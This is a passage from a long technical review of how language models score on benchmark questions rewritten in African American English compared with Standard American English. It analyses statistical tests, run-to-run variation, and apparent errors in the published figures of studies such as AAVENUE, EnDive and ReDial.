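The COPA result does not show that GPT-4-turbo handles AAE as well as SAE. With 12 discordant pairs, only a split of 10 to 2 or wider, a gap of at least 1.6 points, would have been significant by the exact test. Very small test sets are even less informative. *EnDive* kept 26 coding problems in AAE. The exact test needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, so no gap below 23 points could be significant on those problems.

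McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but in MultiRC several questions can share a paragraph. One bad rewrite of that paragraph could change several answers at once, and the test would count each change as separate evidence.

### How much do the errors in AAVENUE overlap?

The counts in the two-by-two tables above are inferred from Gupta and colleagues' accuracy figures and their table "Intersection Over Union Between Incorrect Answers", because they do not print the two-by-two tables themselves. Intersection over union is the number of questions answered wrong in both versions divided by the number answered wrong in at least one. For GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ, it is 10.21%. Gupta and colleagues concluded from such figures that the errors had "minimal overlap" and that the difficulties were specific to each dialect.

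The overlap figures make more sense as the share of all questions that the model got wrong in both versions. Every BoolQ accuracy and overlap figure corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 999, and 10.21% is 102 of them. The COPA accuracy and overlap figures are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 questions. All 25 overlap figures are also lower than the model's error rates in both SAE and AAE, as they must be if they are shares of all questions. An intersection over union of 10.21% is impossible with 117 and 147 errors, because 24 shared errors would give 10.00% and 25 would give 10.46%.

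On this reading, the true overlap for GPT-4o-mini on BoolQ is:

102 / (117 + 147 − 102) = 102 / 162 = 63%

If the errors in the two versions were unrelated, only about 17 questions would be wrong in both. The same calculation for every model and task gives these ranges:

| Task | Questions wrong in both versions, as a share of those wrong in either |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60–70% |
| BoolQ | 52–73% |
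| COPA | 36–54% |
| WSC | 64–93% |
| MultiRC | 23–29% |

If the inference is right, the claim of minimal overlap is wrong for most of the benchmark, because the models mostly failed on the same questions in both varieties and AAE added some further errors. The exception is MultiRC, where GPT-4o-mini got 18.4% of the questions wrong only in AAE and 5.9% wrong only in SAE. Its results therefore differed between the varieties on 24.3% of the questions, nearly twice the 12.5-point gap. The models' individual answers would show whether the inference is right.

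### Correcting for many comparisons

AAVENUE compares five models on five tasks, which makes 25 gaps. Even if no model had trouble with AAE, about one in 20 tests would be significant by chance. With 25 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 72%.

The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. As *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* explains, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it passes, the researcher compares the next one with 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that fails, and that result and all the remaining ones count as not significant. Lin and colleagues used this correction with McNemar's test for ReDial.

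For the five BoolQ comparisons, the inferred counts give p-values from about 0.00005 to 0.011. All five remain significant after correction for those five tests.

The correction matters more for the main accuracy results of Zhou and colleagues, who tested seven models and marked six gaps as significant. Their p-values were 0.003, 0.005, 0.011, 0.028, 0.033, 0.047 and 0.057. The first is below 0.05/7 (0.0071) and the second is below 0.05/6 (0.0083), but the third is above 0.05/5 (0.01), so only the gaps for Qwen 2.5 and Mistral remain significant.

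The other five gaps may still be real. The published statistics match a paired t-test on just four numbers per model: its average gaps in three groups of exam subjects and in logic. A t-test compares the average gap with how much the gaps vary. Mistral's gaps average only 5.3 points but are similar to one another, so its p-value is 0.005, lower than the 0.047 for GPT-4, whose gaps average 8.8 points but vary widely. McNemar's test on all 4,183 matched pairs would use far more of the data and would probably detect most of these gaps easily.

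### Why answers change between identical runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question in the same wording, partly because randomness is deliberately added to its choice of each word. A setting called temperature controls how much. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which allows a fair amount of variation. Lin and colleagues used 0 for their main results, so the model always picks the most probable next word.

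A model's answers to the same prompt can change even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A company's servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in batch size as the main reason the same request gets different results.

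The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is uncertain. If two words are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the effect by running five models ten times each at temperature 0. Their eight tasks came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which Zhou and colleagues also used. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between the best and worst runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 99.6% of questions about following directions the same way all ten times, but 50% of college mathematics questions. Longer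 responses were less stable.

Newer models still have this problem. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, don't accept a temperature of 0.

### Baselines for a dialect gap

Random changes do not favour either variety, so they should not create a consistent gap, and McNemar's test already allows for them. But they make real gaps harder to detect. If random changes added 40 discordant pairs to the BoolQ example, 20 in each direction, the gap would still be 3.0 points, but the statistic would fall from 15 to 9 (900/100).

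Answers that change from run to run also make a model look more sensitive to dialect than it is. GPT-4o-mini had 60 discordant pairs on BoolQ, but AAE may not have caused all of them. A researcher can check by running the SAE questions twice. If the two runs disagreed on 20 questions, the AAE wording would account for only about 40 of the 60 changes.

Running both versions of each question several times and averaging the results makes the comparison more precise. Each question then has a score between 0 and 1 in each variety, and the researcher compares the average difference with its standard error. Wang estimates that averaging would reduce the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so a benchmark with few questions will still give imprecise results.

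Showing that a gap is specific to AAE takes a comparison with SAE paraphrases, not just repeated runs. The paraphrases should preferably be written by the same method as the AAE versions. GPT-4o-mini wrote AAVENUE's AAE questions, so it could also paraphrase the originals in SAE. If accuracy fell by 2 points on the paraphrases and 3 points in AAE, only 1 point of the gap would be specific to AAE. The researcher should then test the AAE questions directly against the paraphrases rather than check whether each gap is significant on its own, because gaps of 2 and 3 points can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold without differing reliably from each other.

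AAVENUE includes neither repeated runs nor SAE paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues did repeat a small part of their experiment. They gave seven models 100 questions in both varieties and collected ten outputs for each version. (Their appendix describes 63 questions instead, one from each of 57 exam subjects and six logic tasks.) They measured how much the answers varied using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

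Here pᵢ is the share of the ten outputs that gave answer i. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree. Zhou and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm, but in base 2 the entropy is 0.47 if nine outputs agree and one differs, and 0.88 if they split seven to three.

GPT-4's average entropy was 0.54 in SAE and 0.90 in AAE. All seven models gave more varied answers in AAE, with entropy increases ranging from 0.27 for Llama 3.2 to 0.47 for Gemma 2. GPT-4's average accuracy over the ten rounds was 88% in SAE and 76% in AAE, so the lower score in AAE did not come from one unlucky run.

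The SAE figure also shows that GPT-4 often changed its answer when the wording stayed the same. If a model gives one answer nine times in ten, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. A single run of each version at this temperature would produce many discordant pairs unrelated to AAE.

The increase in entropy is weaker evidence of a dialect problem than it may seem. Models' answers tend to vary more on questions that are hard for them, so lower accuracy and higher entropy are partly the same finding. An ambiguous rewrite would also produce more varied answers, even from a model that understood AAE perfectly.

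## How large are the gaps on reading and language-understanding tasks?

On most reading tasks, models tested between 2022 and 2025 lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy when the questions were in AAE, and some scored slightly higher. The losses were much larger in two cases. Five models lost 12.5 to 16.2 points on MultiRC in AAVENUE, and most of the models in EnDive lost more than 20 points on WSC.

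### RoBERTa on VALUE (2022)

Ziems and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 with only 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). RoBERTa does not follow written instructions, so they trained it separately for each GLUE task on labelled SAE examples. They then tested it on SAE and AAE versions of the questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

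| Task | SAE | AAE, grammar rules only | AAE, grammar and word list | Gold set | Gap, full rules | Gap, gold set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
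| RTE (similar to MNLI, but much smaller) | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 |

On the four tasks where accuracy fell, the grammatical changes alone caused more than half of the drop. On SST-2, they lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.4 points, and swapping words as well lowered it by another 0.8.

The gaps were slightly larger on the gold set, whose sentences AAE speakers had approved or written, than on the program's output, so unnatural sentences from the program are unlikely to fully explain the gaps. The gold comparison is less exact, though, because SST-2 has only one SAE score, while its gold set has 592 items and its full set has 1,821. A difference of a few tenths of a point could come from which sentences the speakers worked on.

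RTE is the exception, with a higher score in AAE. Ziems and colleagues suggest that this is random variation, because RTE has only about 2,500 examples, compared with about 100,000 for QNLI. Another of their results supports this explanation. RoBERTa scored 68.9% on the SAE questions after training on RTE examples with AAE grammar, 2.5 points more than after training on SAE examples. AAE training is unlikely to make a model better at SAE, so differences of one or two points on RTE probably mean very little.

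The paper's text mentions drops of 1.5% on SST-2 and 0.9% on QNLI. These are smaller than the gaps in the table because they measure the difference between two versions of RoBERTa on the same AAE questions, one trained on SAE examples and the other on both SAE and AAE. The version trained on both scored 94.8% in SAE and 93.9% in AAE on SST-2, so its dialect gap was 0.9 points instead of 2.2. The gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.5 on QNLI and from 0.8 to 0.2 on MNLI, with no loss of accuracy in SAE.

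The same program generated the AAE training examples and test questions, so this result may overstate how easy the problem is to fix. On the gold set, the SST-2 gap was still 1.6 points after training on both varieties.

### Five GPT and Gemini models on AAVENUE (2024)

Newer models can answer questions without separate training for each task. For AAVENUE, Gupta and colleagues tested five of these models on questions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten in AAE. Each cell shows accuracy in SAE, accuracy in AAE and, in brackets, the gap in points.

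| Model | SST-2 | BoolQ | COPA | WSC | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.4 / 88.4 (2.0) | 88.3 / 85.3 (3.0) | 95.4 / 93.2 (2.2) | 60.0 / 57.9 (2.1) | 84.5 / 72.0 (12.5) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.0 / 92.8 (1.2) | 88.1 / 86.5 (1.6) | 97.6 / 96.8 (0.8) | 69.6 / 68.7 (0.9) | 86.2 / 73.7 (12.5) |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 / 87.3 (1.5) | 89.2 / 86.9 (2.3) | 97.2 / 96.4 (0.8) | 70.4 / 67.0 (3.3) | 87.5 / 71.3 (16.2) |
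| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 87.7 / 87.1 (0.6) | 89.7 / 87.3 (2.4) | 91.4 / 92.0 (−0.6) | 48.8 / 48.5 (0.3) | 84.1 / 70.7 (13.4) |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 92.0 / 91.4 (0.6) | 89.5 / 85.9 (3.6) | 97.4 / 95.8 (1.6) | 51.4 / 51.2 (0.2) | 85.9 / 71.9 (14.0) |

The percentages correspond to 1,000 questions each for SST-2 and MultiRC, 999 for BoolQ, 658 for WSC and 500 for COPA.

Outside MultiRC, every gap is below 4 points. Gemini-1.5-Flash did slightly better in AAE on COPA, but by only three questions. On MultiRC, all five models scored at least 12.5 points lower in AAE. GPT-4o's error rate more than doubled, from 12.5% in SAE to 28.7% in AAE.

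Gupta and colleagues say that MultiRC and WSC had the largest declines, but the average gap was larger on BoolQ (2.6 points) than on WSC (1.4 points). The two Gemini models scored close to chance on WSC in both varieties, with gaps of two questions and one question.

The paper also says that GPT-4o-mini struggled more than GPT-4-turbo, particularly on tasks that depend on context. GPT-4o-mini had larger gaps on four of the tasks, but the two models had the same gap on MultiRC, where context matters most. GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o-mini, had the largest gap on MultiRC. Among these five models, the more capable ones did not reliably have smaller gaps.

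### BoolQ with rule-based questions (2025)

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* has the largest test of a single reading task. The study used Multi-VALUE to rewrite BoolQ questions and left the Wikipedia passages in SAE. Multi-VALUE's rules changed 9,077 questions, about nine times as many as AAVENUE has for this task. The three models answered with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot).

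| Model | SAE | AAE | Gap | Right only in SAE | Right only in AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 71.3% | 67.7% | 3.6 | about 910 | about 580 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.4% | 82.6% | 2.8 | about 630 | about 370 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.7% | 85.8% | 1.9 | about 400 | about 220 |

The last two columns, derived from the study's published percentages and counts, help explain a second set of much larger losses in the paper. The study also calculated accuracy in AAE on only the questions a model had answered correctly in SAE. By this measure, the models lost 14.1, 8.1 and 5.0 points.

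The researchers preferred this measure because it focuses on questions that a model can clearly answer in SAE. However, it counts only the answers that became wrong, not those that became right. Gemma 2B lost about 910 correct answers but gained about 580, so its overall accuracy fell by far less than 14 points. If a model's answers varied from run to run, this measure would show a loss even between two runs of the same SAE questions. The larger figures show how unstable the answers are but overstate how much worse the models are in AAE.

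The same study tested other dialects, which gives some indication of whether AAE is unusual. On BoolQ questions, GPT-4o-mini lost 1.9 points in AAE, 1.9 in Southern English, 2.0 in Appalachian English and 3.1 in Singaporean English. AAE was therefore no harder for this model than the other two American dialects, which share several of its grammatical features. Gemma 2B lost more in AAE (3.6 points) than in Southern English (2.1) or Appalachian English (0.4).

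### Seven models on EnDive (2025)

*EnDive* includes the same five reading tasks as AAVENUE, but GPT-4o rewrote the questions, and Gupta and colleagues removed the rewrites closest to the originals. They tested five models zero-shot and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. For the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, they published only chain-of-thought results.

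These are the results for DeepSeek-v3, a large Chinese model released in December 2024:

| Task | AAE items after filtering | Zero-shot, SAE | Zero-shot, AAE | Gap | Chain-of-thought, SAE | Chain-of-thought, AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 865 | 89.97 | 91.91 | −1.9 | 93.12 | 92.25 | 0.9 |
| BoolQ | about 924 | 91.47 | 90.29 | 1.2 | 91.92 | 90.05 | 1.9 |
| COPA | 423 | 96.77 | 97.16 | −0.4 | 97.42 | 96.93 | 0.5 |
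| MultiRC | 986 | 89.07 | 86.92 | 2.2 | 89.76 | 86.41 | 3.4 |
| WSC | 580 | 81.69 | 54.83 | 26.9 | 88.42 | 51.55 | 36.9 |

On MultiRC, the task with the largest gaps in AAVENUE, DeepSeek-v3 scored only 2.2 points lower in AAE than in SAE zero-shot. On WSC it scored 26.9 points lower, and its AAE score was close to chance. Having the model reason in writing widened the WSC gap by raising the SAE score by almost 7 points and lowering the AAE score by about 3.

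The next table compares six of the models. Each cell gives the zero-shot gap followed by the chain-of-thought gap, in points.

| Model | SST-2 | BoolQ | COPA | MultiRC | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | −1.9 / 0.9 | 1.2 / 1.9 | −0.4 / 0.5 | 2.2 / 3.4 | 26.9 / 36.9 |
| GPT-4o | −0.3 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 3.4 | −1.1 / −0.2 | 2.2 / 2.4 | 22.0 / 28.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.9 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 2.0 | −1.2 / −1.0 | 4.1 / 4.3 | 25.4 / 31.8 |
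| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.8 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 3.9 | −1.1 / −0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 9.5 / 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – / 1.5 | – / 1.7 | – / 0.9 | – / 2.3 | – / 24.2 |
| o1 | – / 1.5 | – / 0.4 | – / 0.2 | – / 2.6 | – / 24.0 |

In this table, models consistently did worse in AAE on BoolQ, MultiRC and WSC, but all four models with zero-shot results scored higher in AAE on both COPA and SST-2. These results only partly support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that models consistently do worse on dialect questions.

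WSC also has a large effect on the overall averages. Across all 12 *EnDive* tasks, which include mathematics, logic and coding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average gap was 3.2 points. Without WSC, it would be 1.3.

#### Problems with the published figures

The table leaves out the seventh model, Llama-3-8B Instruct, because its results changed greatly between versions of the paper. In Gupta and colleagues' first version, from February 2025, it scored 57.2% in SAE and 54.1% in AAE on COPA without chain-of-thought prompting. In the published version, from November 2025, those scores are 99.4% and 98.1%. Its published AAE scores on SST-2 also match GPT-4o-mini's to two decimal places with both kinds of prompt. At least some of these figures are probably copying errors. Some of o1's figures probably are too, because its WSC scores for all five dialects are repeated in the row for FOLIO, a logic task.

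The other models' SAE scores raise a more serious question. If a model answers 580 questions, its accuracy must be a whole number divided by 580. DeepSeek-v3's AAE score on WSC is 54.83%, or 318 out of 580. But its SAE score of 81.69% is impossible with 580 questions, because 473 correct answers would give 81.55% and 474 would give 81.72%.

The same check is possible for DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on COPA, MultiRC, SST-2 and WSC. All 24 of their AAE scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers, but only three of their 24 SAE scores do, about as many as chance would produce. Nearly all the SAE scores are also impossible on the full, unfiltered question sets.

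The SAE scores are also surprisingly similar across models. With chain-of-thought prompting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3 and GPT-4o scored 88.43%, 88.42% and 88.55% on WSC, and 89.77%, 89.76% and 89.76% on MultiRC. Their AAE scores on WSC ranged from 51.55% to 71.54%. Averaging several runs could explain the impossible fractions, but not why three companies' models score almost the same in SAE when their AAE scores differ so much.

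The SAE and AAE scores in *EnDive* may therefore not be a clean comparison of matched pairs. Gaps of one or two points in either direction deserve little weight until someone rescores the SAE questions. Only a very large error in the SAE scores could remove the WSC gaps entirely, but a smaller one could account for a good part of them.

### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a SuperGLUE-style AAE test of a model released in 2026. The newest model in the results above is Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025.

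Two papers from 2026 cover related topics, but neither measures how well the ordinary versions of models handle reading or language-understanding tasks in AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to identify five grammatical features in recorded AAE conversations and to write the next turn. *DiaLLM* (2026) includes GLUE and VALUE scores for three small open models, but only after extra training on a particular variety of English. After training on Australian English, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 61.6 on GLUE and 55.9 on VALUE, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.3 and 45.4.

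A new test would also need harder questions, or many more of them. On COPA, Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 99.3% in SAE and 98.4% in AAE, a difference of about four of the 423 questions.

### Agreement between the benchmarks

AAVENUE and *EnDive* both tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, so comparing their scores shows which results recur when the AAE rewrites change. The *EnDive* scores here are zero-shot. Each cell gives SAE accuracy, then AAE accuracy.

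| Task | GPT-4o-mini, AAVENUE | GPT-4o-mini, EnDive | GPT-4o, AAVENUE | GPT-4o, EnDive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 / 88.4 | 89.7 / 90.6 | 88.8 / 87.3 | 89.9 / 90.2 |
| BoolQ | 88.3 / 85.3 | 88.4 / 86.7 | 89.2 / 86.9 | 91.1 / 89.1 |
| COPA | 95.4 / 93.2 | 94.8 / 96.0 | 97.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 97.9 |
| MultiRC | 84.5 / 72.0 | 88.2 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 71.3 | 88.9 / 86.7 |
| WSC | 60.0 / 57.9 | 79.7 / 54.3 | 70.4 / 67.0 | 81.0 / 59.0 |

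The gap is most consistent on BoolQ, where GPT-4o-mini lost 3.0 points in AAVENUE, 1.7 in EnDive and 1.9 with the rule-based questions, although each study produced its AAE questions differently. A loss of 2 or 3 points is a reasonable estimate for models of that generation. The gaps on SST-2 and COPA are also small, but the easier variety differs between the two benchmarks. VALUE found a gap of 2.2 points on SST-2, similar to AAVENUE's, but for a much older model that the researchers had trained on that task.

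The large gaps found in one benchmark do not recur in the other. On MultiRC, the models' SAE scores are roughly the same in both benchmarks, but their AAE scores differ by 12 to 15 points. On WSC, the benchmarks differ more in SAE, where GPT-4o-mini scored 60.0% in one and 79.7% in the other. A general weakness in reading AAE should produce gaps on the same tasks in both benchmarks, so much of the difference between SAE and AAE scores on these tasks probably comes from how each study rewrote or scored the questions.

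## How large are the gaps on mathematics, logic, coding and exam questions?

Most models tested in 2024 and 2025 lost more accuracy on mathematics, logic, coding and exam questions than on reading tasks. On ReDial, 13 models averaged 59.7% in SAE and 52.9% in AAE, a gap of 6.8 points. Average gaps on exam questions ranged from 7 to 11 points across subjects. Two models that reason at length before answering had much smaller gaps. The gap was 2.6 points for o1 on ReDial and averaged about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro on similar tasks in *EnDive*.

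### The seven benchmarks in ReDial

Lin and colleagues tested the 13 models between September and December 2024. The table shows the models' average scores without an added instruction to reason step by step.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | SAE | AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a short Python function | 164 | 63.5% | 59.9% | 3.5 |
| MBPP | Write a simpler Python function | 150 | 62.9% | 52.3% | 10.6 |
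| GSM8K | Solve a grade-school problem in several steps | 150 | 75.3% | 68.7% | 6.7 |
| SVAMP | Solve a short arithmetic problem | 150 | 78.3% | 72.5% | 5.8 |
| LogicBench | Apply a rule of logic to a short story | 200 | 58.9% | 50.7% | 8.2 |
| FOLIO | Decide whether a conclusion follows from premises | 162 | 66.2% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
| AsyncHow | Find the shortest time for a set of tasks | 240 | 30.2% | 21.2% | 9.0 |

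These averages come from the results for each model in the paper's appendix. The preprint's main tables swap the headings for mathematics and logic. With the headings corrected, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 70.6% in mathematics and from 62.2% to 56.4% in logic.

SVAMP problems require only simple arithmetic but often contain a number the solver should ignore. In one, 41 bird families live near a mountain, 35 fly to Asia and 62 fly to Africa, and the question is how many more flew to Africa than to Asia. The answer is 27, and the 41 is irrelevant.

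AsyncHow requires more planning. In one item, a beginner wants to go fishing. The steps are driving to a shop (10 minutes), comparing poles (30), buying a pole (5), buying bait (5), driving to a lake (20) and renting a boat (15). The solver may assume unlimited resources, so the two purchases can happen at the same time. The shortest time is 10 + 30 + 5 + 20 + 15 = 80 minutes. A model that adds up all the steps gets 85. The AAE version gives the order of the steps in sentences such as "You gotta deal with 1 before hittin' the 2."

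On the coding tasks, the model's function must pass every one of a set of automated tests. Lin and colleagues told models to name every function "python_function" so that they would rely less on memorised solutions. A model that writes correct code under another name therefore gets no credit, and GPT-4o sometimes missed the naming instruction when the prompt was in AAE.

MBPP has the largest gap in the table, but it comes mostly from weaker models. Phi-3-Small, a Microsoft model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 63.3% in SAE to 16.7% in AAE. Without Phi-3-Small, the average gap would be 7.6 points on MBPP and 1.6 on HumanEval. The three strongest models, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all scored slightly higher on MBPP in AAE than in SAE.

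### Results for each model

The next table gives each model's accuracy on all 1,216 questions. The last column shows the gap when the researchers used chain-of-thought prompting. They did not try this with o1, which already reasons before it answers.

| Model | SAE | AAE | Gap | Gap with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (preview version) | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
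| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 67.8% | 61.2% | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.8% | 56.2% | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53.1% | 46.0% | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 53.0% | 42.1% | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 51.3% | 45.4% | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 45.6% | 41.0% | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 | 8.6 |
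| Mistral-7B | 29.7% | 21.4% | 8.3 | 5.3 |

Every model scored lower in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for all except Llama-3-8B. Of the significant drops, o1's was the smallest, but it still raised the number of errors by 24%, from 131 to 163. More than half of o1's net loss came from LogicBench, where its score fell from 81.0% to 71.5%.

Chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap for five of the 12 models and widened it for seven.

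On grade-school mathematics, OpenAI's newer models had much smaller gaps than its older ones. On GSM8K, without chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 30.0 points lower in AAE and GPT-4 scored 20.0 points lower. GPT-4o scored 1.3 points higher in AAE, a difference of two questions, and o1 scored 2.7 points lower. The newer models scored between 92% and 96% in both varieties, so these problems were too easy to reveal much of a gap.

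#### Scores below the level of guessing

Some of the lost points probably come from answers the marking program could not use, rather than from faulty logic. Half of ReDial's LogicBench questions have two possible answers and half have four, so random guessing would score 37.5% on average. Mixtral scored 48.5% in SAE but 11.0% in AAE, which is well below chance. The most likely explanation for the AAE score is that Mixtral often failed to give an answer in the required form.

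This benchmark accounts for 75 of the 139 correct answers that Mixtral lost overall. Mistral-7B also scored below chance, with 18.0% in SAE and 5.5% in AAE. Failing to follow an instruction written in AAE is still a failure, but it matters less when a person reads the reply than when a program searches it for an answer between two markers.

Similar problems can lower the SAE score. Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.0% on GSM8K in SAE and 92.0% in AAE. Its predecessor, Llama-3-70B, scored 93.3% on the same SAE questions, so weak mathematical ability is unlikely to explain the newer model's low score. If Llama-3.1-70B had also scored 93.3% in SAE, its overall gap would have been about 3 points larger.

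### GPT-4o and the planning task

Without chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o had the largest gap of the 13 models, at 11.6 points, but most of it came from AsyncHow. The table shows how many questions GPT-4o got right on each benchmark. A negative gap means it did better in AAE.

| Benchmark | Right in SAE | Right in AAE | Net loss | Net loss with chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 143 | 133 | 10 | 6 |
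| MBPP | 105 | 106 | −1 | −3 |
| GSM8K | 140 | 142 | −2 | 5 |
| SVAMP | 140 | 137 | 3 | 4 |
| LogicBench | 144 | 137 | 7 | 14 |
| FOLIO | 152 | 141 | 11 | 2 |
| AsyncHow | 188 | 75 | 113 | 24 |
| Total | 1,012 | 871 | 141 | 52 |

AsyncHow makes up a fifth of the questions but accounts for 113 of the 141 correct answers GPT-4o lost, or 9.3 points of its 11.6-point gap. The model's accuracy on this task fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. On the other six benchmarks together, it answered 28 fewer of the 976 questions correctly, a gap of 2.9 points, which is close to its gaps on BoolQ.

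With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's accuracy on AsyncHow was 76.2% in SAE and 66.2% in AAE, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 10. GPT-4o could therefore solve most of the AAE planning problems, but did so much less often unless the prompt told it to reason. It may have reasoned through the SAE versions without that instruction. Across the other six benchmarks, it again gave 28 fewer correct answers in AAE than in SAE, so its overall gap shrank only because of the planning task.

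Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern on AsyncHow, where chain-of-thought prompting reduced its gap from 27.9 points to 7.9. GPT-4's gap grew from 8.3 points to 22.5 because its SAE score rose and its AAE score fell.

The average gap for all 13 models depends much less on this task. Without AsyncHow, it would still be about 6.3 points.

### Exam questions and symbolic logic

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models on 2,850 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 1,333 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The models were GPT-4 Turbo (which they call GPT-4), GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. The accuracy figures below are for chain-of-thought prompting.

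| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo, SAE | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE | Gap | Gaps of the other six models | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 | 3.8 to 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 14.2 | 6.4 to 15.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 11.7 | 4.3 to 14.6 | 10.3 |
| Symbolic logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.8 | 0.7 to 6.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo made almost twice as many errors on social science questions in AAE as in SAE (28.9% against 14.7%). It was the most accurate model on all three groups of exam questions, yet its social science gap was the second largest, after Gemma 2's.

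The paper gives an average relative drop of 18.2% in the humanities, but its published accuracy figures give 15.5%, the same as in social science. The logic results may also contain an error, because Mistral's scores (46.6% in SAE and 39.9% in AAE) are nearly identical to Gemma 2's (46.6% and 40.0%), although Mistral did far worse on exam questions.

The exam gaps are several times larger than GPT-4o's gap of 2.9 points on most of ReDial. Exam questions may be more sensitive to dialect, but a language model rewrote them, and some of the slang it used changed their meaning.

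Zhou and colleagues also measured the readability of the models' explanations with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with shorter sentences and fewer syllables per word. All seven models wrote simpler explanations for AAE questions. GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose from 40.5 to 48.5, and the increases for the other models ranged from 4.6 to 11.2. Scores below 50 correspond roughly to college-level text. Six of the seven models wrote at that level for SAE questions, compared with two for AAE questions.

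The researchers saw the simpler explanations as a possible sign of lost depth, but a student might also find them clearer. The readability score does not show which is true, because it does not measure whether an explanation is complete or correct.

### Mathematics, logic and coding in EnDive

*EnDive* includes seven reasoning tasks, all from benchmarks that ReDial also uses. Each cell in the table gives the zero-shot gap, then the gap with chain-of-thought prompting. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the chain-of-thought gap is available.

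| Task | DeepSeek-v3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.7 / 6.2 | 32.0 / 4.5 | 15.0 / 23.9 | – / −1.6 |
| SVAMP | 1.4 / 3.5 | 3.3 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 25.2 | – / 0.7 |
| HumanEval | 1.8 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 8.9 | 5.7 / −2.3 | – / 0.6 |
| MBPP | 0.6 / −12.2 | 0.4 / −10.1 | −2.5 / −11.4 | – / −0.8 |
| FOLIO | 11.3 / 10.6 | 8.6 / 9.9 | 12.7 / 11.3 | – / 3.3 |
| LogicBench, multiple choice | 4.1 / 9.7 | 3.6 / 4.8 | −2.2 / 11.2 | – / 2.2 |
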